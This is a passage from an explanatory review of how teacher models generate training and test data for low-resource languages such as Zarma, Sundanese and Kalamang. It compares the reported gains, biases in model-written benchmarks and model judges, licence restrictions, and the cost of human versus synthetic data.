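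Training did little in languages where the student was already fairly good, improving it on only one of five tests in Telugu and two of five in Bengali. Devine and colleagues found that the students with the lowest initial scores generally gained the most. They published no scores for the teacher or any proprietary model, so the share of the gap recovered is unknown. They chose most of the languages from those with at least 50,000 web documents, to make sure the teacher could write them. Many of Indonesia's smaller languages would probably fall below that minimum.

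### Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde

In some languages, few models can serve as teachers. One is Zarma, a West African language with more than six million speakers. Keita, Diarra and colleagues (2025), in *InstructLR*, estimated that 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's Zarma drafts needed correction, compared with 25% for the open DeepSeek-V3, 70% for GPT-4o and 95% for Llama 3 8B. They chose Gemini as the teacher. DeepSeek-V3's large lead over GPT-4o again shows that a famous model isn't necessarily a good teacher.

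The team had Mistral 7B write 50,000 instructions in French, which Zarma speakers also commonly use. Gemini translated each instruction into Zarma and wrote an answer in Zarma. Another Gemini model then checked the drafts against 3,000 clean Zarma sentences, 20 grammar rules and some glossaries.

The checker passed about 86% of the drafts, corrected 5% and sent 9% to native speakers as faulty. More than half of the faulty ones had fluency problems, and the others had wrong suffixes or tenses. Among the drafts the checker had changed, native speakers judged 78% already correct. Nobody reports a human check of the roughly 43,000 drafts that passed. The checks covered grammar and fluency but not facts, so Gemini's factual errors could have reached the students.

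The team produced sets of the same size in Bambara and Fulfulde. Native speakers read 300 unfiltered drafts in each language and found fluency problems in 26% of the Bambara drafts and 17% of the Fulfulde. Gemini had used a Hindi word in one Bambara draft and a Russian word in another.

The best student model was Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison student in this table was trained on the same French instructions, machine-translated into the target language.

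| | Zarma | Bambara | Fulfulde |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, untrained | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| BLEU, machine-translated data | 13.5 | 21.3 | 19.7 |
| BLEU, Gemini's data | 22.8 | 30.1 | 28.9 |
| Correctness (1–5), machine-translated data | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Correctness (1–5), Gemini's data | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The BLEU scores are biased toward the student trained on Gemini's data. The test answers came from the same Gemini-written collection, so the scores partly measure how closely a student imitates Gemini. Native speakers' correctness ratings are more convincing. The speakers also preferred the Gemini-trained student's answers to the other student's in 78% to 84% of comparisons.

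The untrained model could barely produce a sentence in any of the three languages, so this is a large practical improvement. But a correctness rating of 2.9 out of 5 in Zarma is still mediocre. Keita and colleagues did not have Gemini answer the same test questions, so their results don't show how far the student model still is from matching it.

### Tutors for ten African languages

In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) trained assistants for a narrower purpose, teaching African languages to English speakers. They collected nearly 195,000 dictionary entries in ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the entries to write conversations between a learner and a tutor, such as vocabulary quizzes, corrections of mistakes and explanations of customs. Native speakers checked 100 samples per language and found the quality acceptable.

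The students, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, first learned from these conversations through ordinary training. They then went through preference training, which teaches a model to favour a good answer over a bad one to the same question. Gemini wrote the good answers and small open models wrote the bad ones. Preference training alone helped less than ordinary training, probably because it teaches a model to choose between answers it can already produce and does little to teach it a language.

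GPT-5.2 graded the tutors on how well they followed the request, taught the material, used the language and wrote naturally. Llama's average rose from 58.5% to 69.9% and Gemma's from 59.9% to 65.9%. However, Gemma scored clearly higher on overlap with Gemini's reference answers, with 35.9 to Llama's 30.0. Human judgments of the two tutors would help settle which measure to trust, since GPT-5.2 and the native speakers often gave different scores when they rated the same 100 samples.

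The tutors explain words and grammar in English, so a good score doesn't mean that a model could hold a conversation in Yoruba. Belay and colleagues did not test Gemini or any other proprietary model as a tutor. Their experiment, like the Zarma one, shows that data from a proprietary teacher helped, but it doesn't measure the gap between the trained models and that teacher.

### Synthetic text for pretraining

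All these student models learned from requests and responses. A teacher model can also write continuous text for pretraining, but so far such text has at best worked about as well as real web text.

Older work used machine translation. *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024) trained Hindi and Gujarati models entirely on translated text. Even when that text was filtered, the models did slightly worse than models trained on clean original text, and further training on real web text improved them.

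The largest recent attempt is *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025), from the Indian company Krutrim. It used open models to generate about 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages, including textbook sections, blog posts and stories. Human raters chose the models to write in each language, preferring Llama 3.3 70B for Odia, Krutrim's own model for Gujarati, and several models for Punjabi. About 70% of the tokens came from prompts containing an English document, so much of the collection retells English web pages in Indian languages.

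The teacher models made the familiar mistake of writing in the wrong language. When asked to write in Gujarati about a news article that mentioned the government of Telangana, where people speak Telugu, one of them wrote in Telugu. The team found that source texts in Indian languages usually led to fewer rejected outputs than English ones, but that instructions worked best in English.

They then compared synthetic with real text in two experiments on a model with 1 billion parameters. In one, they continued training an existing Llama model on 50 billion tokens, 30% of them in Indian languages and either synthetic or from the web. In the other, they trained a model from scratch on 15 billion tokens of Indian web text, then either repeated that text three more times or switched to synthetic text. These are the percentages of correct answers:

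| Test | Guessing | Existing model, web | Existing model, synthetic | New model, web repeated | New model, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 50 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 49.1 | 49.9 |
| Causes and effects | 50 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Same meaning or not | 50 | 78.2 | 73.6 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Language inference | 33 | 43.3 | 40.3 | 33.0 | 33.9 |
| Exam questions | 25 | 28.3 | 28.2 | 23.5 | 23.6 |
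| Science questions | 25 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 21.0 |

With the existing model, synthetic text raised scores by about a point on two tests, lowered them by three to five points on two others, and made no real difference on the rest. Manoj and colleagues conclude that it can be an effective substitute for real text. That is a fair rough summary, but the losses were larger than the gains.

The new model is the more relevant experiment here because it was meant to represent a language with little text. But both versions did no better than guessing on almost every test, so the scores can't show which kind of text was better. The version with synthetic text learned to predict text faster, but that made no visible difference on tests this hard.

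A mixture of real and synthetic text may work better than either alone. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which doesn't focus on low-resource languages, found that training on one third rephrased web text and two thirds original web text could reach the same text-prediction accuracy five to ten times faster than training on original web text alone. Training on only rephrased text was no faster, and training on only textbook-style text did notably worse.

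That recipe needs twice as much real text as synthetic. Goldfish found 142 million tokens of Sundanese, so at the same ratio a teacher could usefully add only about 71 million, which is very little for pretraining. The best ratio may be different when real text is so scarce, but these studies didn't test that in a language like Sundanese.

### Permission to train on a model's output

A proprietary teacher model may produce good data that a developer isn't allowed to use freely. In 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. A program that sorts complaints in Sundanese is unlikely to compete with ChatGPT, but a general Sundanese assistant might. Companies also revise their terms, so the rules could change during a project that takes several years.

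Publishing the data under an open licence doesn't necessarily solve this. Keita and colleagues released their Gemini-written datasets under a licence that lets others reuse and adapt them, even commercially. The licence covers only the rights the researchers can grant, so it doesn't cancel any promises they made to Google when they used its service. It's less clear whether those promises bind someone who only downloads the data.

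Open teachers have licence conditions too, so the best teacher in a test may not be the most usable. Cohere's licence for Aya Expanse and Command A, the two leading teachers in Indonesian, forbids commercial use. Meta lets developers train other models on Llama 3.1's output, but if they distribute a new model, its name must start with "Llama". Google extends Gemma 3's restrictions to models trained on its output to imitate it. IBM's Granite and OpenAI's GPT-OSS have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and places no such limits on training.

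For a university or start-up in Indonesia, these differences may matter more than a few points on a benchmark. Data from GPT-OSS improved a small model in both Javanese and Sundanese, and anyone can keep a copy of GPT-OSS. If the developers later find a mistake in their prompts, they can regenerate the data with the same teacher model, which is no longer possible with GPT-4 Turbo because it has been retired.

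## When does synthetic data only measure the gap?

Synthetic data measures the gap without narrowing it when a strong model's questions are used to test other models but not to train them. Such tests are biased. If the same model also supplies the answers, the score measures how often other models match its answers, including the wrong ones. In experiments from 2025, leading models did better on tests they had written than on each other's, especially when they wrote in languages they handled poorly.

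### A test with wrong answers in its key

Suppose GPT-4 writes 100 multiple-choice questions in Sundanese and marks the wrong option as correct in 20 of them. A Sundanese speaker who knows every answer will score 80. GPT-4 will score 100 if it answers as it did when it wrote the key, and so will a model that copies those answers perfectly, although 20 of them are wrong. The test therefore puts the speaker 20 points behind GPT-4, when the speaker is really 20 points ahead.

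Wrong keys can also reverse the order of two students. In this invented example, one student has learned from books by Sundanese authors and the other from GPT-4's output:

| | Right on the 80 sound questions | Right on the 20 with a wrong key | Same mistake as GPT-4 | Truly right | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of books | 75 | 15 | 0 | 90 | 75 |
| Student of GPT-4 | 70 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 85 |
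| GPT-4 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

On this test, the student model trained on books scores 25 points below GPT-4, and the one trained on GPT-4's output scores only 15 points below. But the first is actually more accurate than GPT-4 and the second is less accurate, so a developer who relied on the test would pick the worse student.

An error rate of 20% is high, but real answer keys do contain mistakes. In *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote mathematics tests in English, and OpenAI's o3-mini judged between 82% and 93% of the answers in the keys correct.

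An answer key with errors can raise the scores of even those models that never trained on the output of the model that wrote it, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection. Accurate models shared mistakes more often than weak ones did.

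### Wrong keys, familiar topics and familiar wording

Answer keys that contain GPT-4's mistakes exaggerate its lead over any model that doesn't make all the same mistakes. They exaggerate it less over models trained on GPT-4's output that have copied many of those mistakes, so these models look better than equally good models trained on other data. A speaker of the language can remove this effect by checking every answer in the key.

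When GPT-4 writes the test questions, its choice of topics can make its measured lead over open models too large or too small. It can't write questions about customs it has no information about, so the test leaves out questions that it would fail and that a model with better local knowledge could answer. This exaggerates GPT-4's lead. But the topics it does cover may be so familiar that weaker models can answer the questions too, which shrinks the lead. In the Indonesian and Sundanese tests by Putri and colleagues, the second effect evidently outweighed the first, since open models trailed by less on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on native speakers'. Correcting the generated questions doesn't fix the choice of topics, because it doesn't add the missing questions.

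The wording matters because a model may process its own phrasing more easily. That favours the model that wrote the text, and probably also student models trained on a lot of its output. To remove this effect, people would have to rewrite the sentences, not just correct the answers and typos.

Yuan and colleagues estimated the size of each effect by dividing a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, then comparing the results on a test the model had generated and on a human-written one. In mathematics, this relative score was 0.103 higher on the model's own tests, so a model of average ability would appear about 10% better than average. On a broad test of language understanding, the advantage was 0.058.

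They then changed one ingredient at a time. To isolate wrong keys, for example, they kept the human-written questions but let the model supply the answers. These are each effect's shares of the three combined:

| Effect | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 67% | 80% |
| Topics | 18% | 11% |
| Wording | 15% | 9% |

Correcting the answers should therefore remove most of the bias in English. The estimate for topics is the least certain, because o3-mini reworded and answered the questions, which people should have done. Wording may matter much more in languages that models write badly.

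### Translation tests from Bemba, Aymara and Luo

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote a text graded its translations. The table shows each translator's average rank, where 1 is best and tied translations share a rank.

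| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. A buyer who looked only at Claude's test would have picked Claude, which came last on the other two.

Xu and colleagues replaced the model judge with MetricX-QE, a program that scores translations, to separate the effect of a model writing the test texts from the effect of it grading the translations. GPT-4.1's advantage on its own test fell only from 0.29 to 0.24 of a rank, so most of it came from the texts. Claude's fell from 0.55 to 0.09, so the grading accounted for most of it. Gemini's roughly halved, from 0.26 to 0.12.

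The advantage nearly disappeared when the models wrote the texts in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara. It never exceeded 0.15 of a rank, and some models ranked themselves slightly lower than the others did. Xu and colleagues explain this by saying that all three models write varied English, but in Bemba and Aymara each relies on its own small set of words and patterns. About 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating phrases, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias, which supports the explanation.

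Gemini also appears to have left out what it couldn't translate. In the main experiment, the prompt asked for each text together with its English translation. When Xu and colleagues asked for the Bemba text alone, Gemini's error score for translating it was 8.5, compared with 2.7 for the texts it had written with a translation. The other two models' scores changed by less than a point between the two prompts.

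Results for open-ended chatbot answers were less uniform. Gemini's advantage rose from 0.02 of a rank in English to 0.39 in Bemba, but GPT-4.1's was about 0.2 in both. No speaker of Bemba or Aymara graded anything in these experiments. The baseline was the other two models' judgments, which could also be wrong.

### Model judges and native speakers

Developers often use another model to grade an assistant's open-ended answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work. Twenty-three compared the judge's scores with human ratings or trusted labels in at least one language, sometimes only in English. Eight made no such comparison, including three that judged text in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. The review also cites Hada and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human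 raters disagreed, especially in languages with less data or non-Latin scripts.

Direct comparisons of model judges with native speakers are mostly discouraging. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares ratings from three speakers and three small open judges on 100 model-written texts in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. One of the judges was a version of M-Prometheus, which Miranda and colleagues used to grade their teachers' data. The speakers agreed with each other reasonably well. The judges' ratings correlated with the speakers' at 0.46 for grammar and only 0.16 for how correct the Bashkir was, and the second figure could be chance. The judges also ranked some of the models that wrote the texts in the opposite order from the speakers.

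A model used as a judge can be consistent and still disagree with people. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model marked and labelled passages in AI-written stories for African communities. For Hausa, repeated runs agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.82, but the model agreed with human annotators at only 0.08, or 0.20 when partly overlapping passages counted. People also disagreed with each other about these stories, so part of the mismatch arises because the task is subjective. A judge can also be inconsistent when the language changes. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o did best, but its highest value was 0.54.

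A developer also can't correct a judge's scores by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error can go in either direction. GPT-4's scores were too high in Hada and colleagues' study, but GPT-5.2's were too low for the African language tutors that Belay and colleagues trained. Native speakers usually rated the tutors higher than GPT-5.2 did, especially on teaching and accurate language. The two sets of ratings were closer on coherence and naturalness.

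The best result for model judges comes from a test that hardly requires them to read the low-resource language. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and a panel of three model judges compared the two English versions. The panel agreed with professional annotators about as well for low-resource languages as for others, with a correlation of 0.78. The test is a sensible check of whether meaning survives, but it can miss clumsy Sundanese that a model translates back into good English.

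In another part of M-GATE, models had to spot grammatical errors in single sentences. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of more than 50 models scored 0.36, and most mistakes were faulty sentences accepted as correct. Linguists had picked the hardest sentences they could find, so the score understates how well models handle ordinary errors. Still, a judge with this weakness would miss many of a student's errors.

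The risk is greater when the judge was also the student's teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two models on responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B to the same 30,000 prompts. The teachers then judged the students against each other in English. With the larger student model, the bias between GPT-4o and Gemini was 28%, as if each teacher had awarded its own student 64% of the wins and the other's student 36%. There was almost no bias between GPT-4o and Llama. The bias was greater with smaller students, perhaps because they learn a teacher's format more easily than its substance. Small students are also the kind that most low-resource projects can afford.

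### What imitation gained in 2023

Early in 2023, developers began training open models on ChatGPT's output, and several announced that their models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on nearly 90,000 ChatGPT examples covering a wide range of requests.

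In the first results, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The students had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the trained model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

Factual accuracy did not follow. These are scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge in English, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA:

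| Training | Score | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond LLaMA's own | 20 | – |
| Broad set of ChatGPT conversations | 15 | −45% |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 27 | 64% |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | – |

Training on the broad set made the student worse at factual questions, while a much smaller set aimed at this one task closed nearly two thirds of the gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, and that imitation mainly teaches it to present that knowledge. They advised developers to build better base models. Their raters had been easy to impress because people who don't know a subject have trouble telling a confident wrong answer from a right one.

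These were small English experiments on models that are now obsolete, but later work in low-resource languages shows a similar division. In the Kakugo project, for example, synthetic data improved translation far more than general knowledge. Imitation is more useful in these languages, though, because a model that can barely write Javanese lacks the fluency that imitation teaches well. LLaMA could already write English, so a gain in style added little.

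Later evidence also supports the advice about base models. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Sainz, Perez and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1 to Basque and deliberately avoided proprietary teachers. They trained 17 versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, combining Basque text with instructions generated by Llama. About 1,680 Basque speakers compared the answers, along with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team also trained a 70-billion-parameter version on Basque text without any Basque instructions, and it was competitive with both proprietary models. An open model can evidently come close to GPT-4o without using it as a teacher, in a language with about a thousandth of the web presence of English.

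### The case for model-written tests

A biased test can still be useful, because the realistic alternative may be no test at all. Paying native speakers to write questions is expensive compared with generating them synthetically, and for many languages nobody has raised the money or found the writers.

Wrong keys also do little harm when the models are weak. Suppose one model can correctly answer 30 of the 100 questions in the invented test and another can answer 50. If their mistakes are unrelated to GPT-4's, the 20 wrong keys lower each score by about a fifth, to roughly 24 and 40, and the better model still scores clearly higher. Wrong keys matter most among high-scoring models, where they can outnumber the real differences between models.

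When Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each tested three open models in Bemba, all three testers ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B last. Xu and colleagues conclude that leading models can reliably compare much weaker ones. Agreement among the testers is weaker evidence than agreement with Bemba speakers would be, but self-preference is unlikely to have produced the same order three times.

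Matching GPT-4 would also be useful where no open model is strong, as Putri and colleagues argue. In the worked example, 20 answer keys are wrong, so copying GPT-4's mistakes can add at most 20 points to a student's score. A student that rises from 40 to 90 must therefore have gained at least 30 points on questions with correct keys. An Indonesian company could use that improvement even if the student had also learned some of GPT-4's errors.

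Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by having several models pool their topics, reword each other's questions and reconsider their answers after seeing the others'. Across their English experiments, the average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between scores on model-written and human-written tests rose from 0.66 to 0.83, with about 30% more computation. This supports Putri and colleagues' plan to add questions from other models, but mistakes that all the models share would remain.

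Human correction also helps. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) rated samples from a dozen tests of Icelandic. Fewer than half of the questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from Wikipedia were valid. One invalid question was about the parents of a man who doesn't appear in its source article. A similar test, written by GPT-4o and then checked and corrected by people, was much better, although some errors remained.

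The reply holds for choosing among weak models and tracking large improvements, but not for claiming that a student has caught up with its teacher, where shared mistakes, missing topics and familiar wording have the most influence.

### What a valid demonstration needs

A study can show that synthetic data closed a gap only if the student model trained on data from the teacher model whose lead is in question. If the data comes from somewhere else, a good result is not evidence about distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

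People have to write the test, and the teacher must not have seen it. Yuan and colleagues found that human-written tests had leaked into some models' training and inflated their scores on those tests, so the models did relatively badly on model-written ones. Burkert and colleagues keep M-GATE's questions private for this reason. Translating an English test is a poor substitute for writing one in the target language. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), a test written in Chinese correlated at 0.68 with human preferences between models, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of an English test. Translations credited to people also need checking. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspected machine translation in an Icelandic test from professional translators because it offers the bird as an answer where it should offer the country Turkey.

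To calculate how much of the gap the student closed, developers need the teacher's score on the same test. They also need a control student that starts from the same model and trains on a similar amount of real text. In Basque, real text alone raised accuracy by up to 12 points, so without this control a developer could credit the teacher with an improvement that any decent Basque text would have produced.

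Here is how four experiments compare with these conditions:

| Experiment | Data from a stronger teacher | Test | Teacher's own score | Control on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, Pecher and colleagues | Yes, Llama 3 70B | Human data | Yes | Yes |
| Translation, Susanto and colleagues | Partly, GPT-3.5 | Human translations | Yes | No |
| Tagalog assistant, Miranda and colleagues | Yes, Gemma 3 27B | Philippine benchmark | Yes | Public data, much of it partly machine-made |
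| Basque assistant, Sainz and colleagues | No, Llama 3.1 itself | Benchmarks and 1,680 speakers | Yes | Yes |

Classification comes closest, although the teacher's prompt gave it less help than its data gave the students. The teacher may also have seen the public tests. For a general assistant, the Tagalog and Basque experiments each lack something the other has.

The published work in Javanese and Sundanese falls further short of the standard. The Kakugo team gave no score for its teacher, and Pranida and colleagues compared synthetic stories with translations rather than with training stories written by native speakers. The 1,499 Sundanese questions that native speakers wrote for Putri and colleagues could serve as the test, but they have been public since 2024, so a team using a newer teacher would need to commission some new ones.

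## What do native speakers, dictionaries and real texts add?

Native speakers, dictionaries and books can supply words and facts that a teacher model never learned. When researchers gave three proprietary models a list of dictionary words in addition to a few sentences by a native speaker, the models wrote better Acehnese but worse Javanese. Human data is also expensive. In an English experiment that spent equal amounts on human and synthetic data, synthetic data did at least as well at every budget up to $1,000.

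A model that has never encountered *kalis*, the word for dough kneaded until smooth, won't use it no matter how many recipes it writes. A dictionary can supply the word, and a speaker who bakes can describe how the dough should feel.

### Writing from a dictionary

Word lists exist for about 70% of the world's languages, while Wikipedia and Common Crawl have text in only about 4%. Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, used such lists to help models write in six languages. Their method has four steps:

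1. The researchers put a published dictionary into a standard format, with each word's meaning, part of speech and, where possible, an example. They estimate how common a word is from how often its English translation appears in Google Books.
2. A native speaker writes 40 sentences and five short paragraphs, and notes which dictionary entries they use.
3. For each new text, a program draws 300 words from the dictionary. Thirty come from the 500 or so most common words, and 270 from rarer words related to a single topic, such as food or health.
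4. The model receives three of the speaker's texts with their word lists, followed by the 300 new words. It then writes a sentence or paragraph using whichever words fit.

Keeping to a single topic matters because hundreds of unrelated rare words would be hard for a model to combine. The frequency estimates are rough because English counts are a poor guide to how often Javanese speakers use each word. For example, Javanese has separate words for rice in the field (*pari*), uncooked rice (*beras*) and cooked rice (*sega*), while English uses "rice" for all three.

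The models were Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheaper models in their families. Two speakers of each language rated the texts for fluency from 1 to 5. The table shows the average results with the speaker's examples alone, then with the word list added. The fluency and variety scores are for 15-word sentences. Variety is the share of word sequences, one to five words long, that are distinct and consist entirely of dictionary words.

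| Language | Fluency | Words not in the dictionary | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.99 → 4.91 | 1.8% → 1.4% | 0.57 → 0.83 |
| Vietnamese | 4.83 → 4.02 | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.52 → 0.82 |
| Javanese | 4.13 → 3.73 | 20.0% → 9.0% | 0.31 → 0.61 |
| Minangkabau | 3.79 → 4.02 | 22.1% → 6.4% | 0.32 → 0.67 |
| Acehnese | 3.24 → 3.89 | 31.5% → 6.4% | 0.21 → 0.64 |
| Hitu | 2.33 → 2.87 | 60.9% → 6.0% | 0.06 → 0.64 |

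The word list made the biggest difference in the languages the models were weakest in. Given only a topic to write about in Hitu, a small language of the Maluku Islands, Claude replied in English that it didn't know the language well enough. With the examples and the word list, it wrote a five-word sentence that earned full marks and a paragraph that scored 3. Across all three models, Hitu paragraphs still averaged only 2.8, below the level at which raters considered the meaning clear.

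Sinanta and colleagues measure how often a model drifts into another language by the share of its words missing from the dictionary. This favours the word-list method, because its words come from the same dictionary used for scoring. The measure would also count a correct Hitu word as a mistake if it was not among the dictionary's 1,347 entries. The variety score has the same bias, except in Indonesian and Vietnamese, where nearly all the words were in the dictionary whichever method was used. In those two languages, the higher scores reflect a real gain in variety.

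The lower fluency in Javanese seems to come mainly from the choice of dictionary, which covers the variety spoken in Yogyakarta. The researchers report comments from one rater, who speaks the Arekan dialect and found some of the words unfamiliar. The two Javanese raters agreed only weakly with each other, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The Vietnamese dictionary contained many valid but uncommon words and lacked some everyday ones.

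The averages also hide large differences between models. Given only a topic, Gemini scored 4.87 for its 15-word Minangkabau sentences and Claude scored 2.08. Compared with examples alone, the word list raised Claude's score by about 0.8 points and lowered Gemini's by 0.35. A developer whose teacher model already writes the language well may therefore be better off without the list.

These are among the most recent human ratings of how well proprietary models write Indonesia's regional languages. They suggest that even the cheaper models write mostly correct, readable Javanese, but that quality falls quickly in smaller languages. Sinanta and colleagues also tried two open models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but left them out of the full study because their writing was much less fluent.

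They have not yet trained a model on any of this text, so we don't know whether a student model would learn more from it. Greater variety should help, since repetitive examples are one reason synthetic data stops being useful in large amounts. Without the word list, the share of distinct word sequences in Gemini's Minangkabau text fell by more than half as the text grew from 100 sentences to 1,000. With the list, the share also fell but stayed higher throughout.

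### Sentences from grammar books

A grammar book adds rules and translated example sentences to the vocabulary. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) used such books for Kalamang, an endangered language of the Karas Islands in Indonesia; Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect in Switzerland; and Mandan, a critically endangered language in the United States.

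They extracted between 750 and 900 real sentences with English translations from each book, along with its rules and, for the first two languages, its word list. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash replace one word at a time in 400 of the sentences. A sentence about catching a fish might become one about catching a turtle, with any endings changed to follow the book's rules. Finally, they trained copies of the same model to translate from each language into English.

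They tried 32 versions of the synthetic data per language. These combined four types of word to replace, two ways of supplying the grammar (short rules or whole sections of the book) and four amounts of data, from 5 to 20 new sentences for each original. The scores are chrF++ (overlap with a human translation):

| | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini without training | 11.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
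| Trained on the real sentences only | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Synthetic data, average of 32 versions | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Synthetic data, best version | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| Sections of the grammar book in the prompt, no training | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |

On average, training on synthetic sentences gave scores two points higher than training on the real ones in Kalamang, but lower scores in Tuatschin and Mandan. The best synthetic versions gained between 3 and 9 points, but these gains are probably too high, since the highest of 32 scores is usually partly due to luck. In Kalamang, 75% of the versions beat training on the real sentences, compared with 59% in Tuatschin and 16% in Mandan.

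No single method worked best in every language. In Kalamang, whole sections of the book raised the score by an average of 3.6 points and short rules by only 0.5, while in the other languages the two did about equally well. Replacing nouns was the most reliable choice in Kalamang, and replacing verbs was the most reliable in Tuatschin. In Tuatschin, five new sentences per original lowered the score by 7 points, but all eight versions with 15 per original raised it. In Mandan, all eight versions with 20 per original did worse than the real sentences. The model had begun to write grammatical annotations instead of translations.

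Kalamang's best result came from putting sections of the book in the prompt without any training. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that this works best when a model has no previous knowledge of a language. But the Mandan book hardly helped, even though they believe Mandan was absent from Gemini's training. How each book explains the grammar may matter as much as the language.

Swapping words gives the student model more vocabulary, but every new sentence keeps the structure of one of the 400 originals. Some of the new sentences were grammatical but made little sense. The study tested only translation into English, and no native speakers checked the results, so it doesn't show that a model can learn to write Kalamang this way.

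### Human and synthetic data for the same money

Most comparisons of human and synthetic data use the same number of examples of each, although a human example can cost a hundred times as much. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead compares them at equal cost, in English, on two tasks, giving helpful answers and writing summaries. Each example is a pair of responses. People marked the better response in the human data, and an open model marked it in the synthetic data.

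The researchers estimated that a human example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one or two cents. For the helpfulness task, $1,000 buys about 770 human examples or 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used another model to judge how often the trained models' answers beat reference answers.

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data helped little at those budgets. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 human examples, it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three students on helpfulness, but for none on summaries. A small amount of human data also made results worse. Qwen2.5 7B won 41% of its summary comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human examples, and 53% after 12,000.

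Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024), another study in English, is more favourable to mixing. It reports that on one test of language inference, matching the gain from 200 extra human examples took more than 17,000 extra synthetic ones. That is about 85 synthetic examples for each human one, so human data would be the better buy if it cost less than 85 times as much. In the experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, human data cost about 130 times as much for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summaries, so the better buy can easily change with the task.

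Older multilingual studies also found that synthetic data cost less than human data for similar or better results. *Leveraging LLMs for Synthesizing Training Data Across Many Languages* (2023) trained a search model on 200,000 synthetic pairs, which cost about $1,000. The model did about as well as one trained on 15,200 human pairs, which would have cost $14,100. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Code-Mixed Data Augmentation in Sentiment Analysis* (2024) studied posts that mix Spanish and English. Adding 50,000 synthetic sentences, which cost $38, improved a classifier by 9.3%. A human-labelled set a fifth the size improved it by 7.5% and cost about 40 times as much.

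None of these studies is a good guide to Sundanese, because teacher models write fluent English and Spanish. In the English experiments, the synthetic results seem to have levelled off because of the data's quality, not the budget. A teacher that makes more mistakes would probably reach its limit sooner and at a lower level, leaving more for human data to add. The results of Pecher and colleagues fit this. The largest advantage of human data was half as big in high-resource languages as in the others. When examples were placed in a prompt, human ones were ahead by about 2 points in high-resource languages and 4 in the others.

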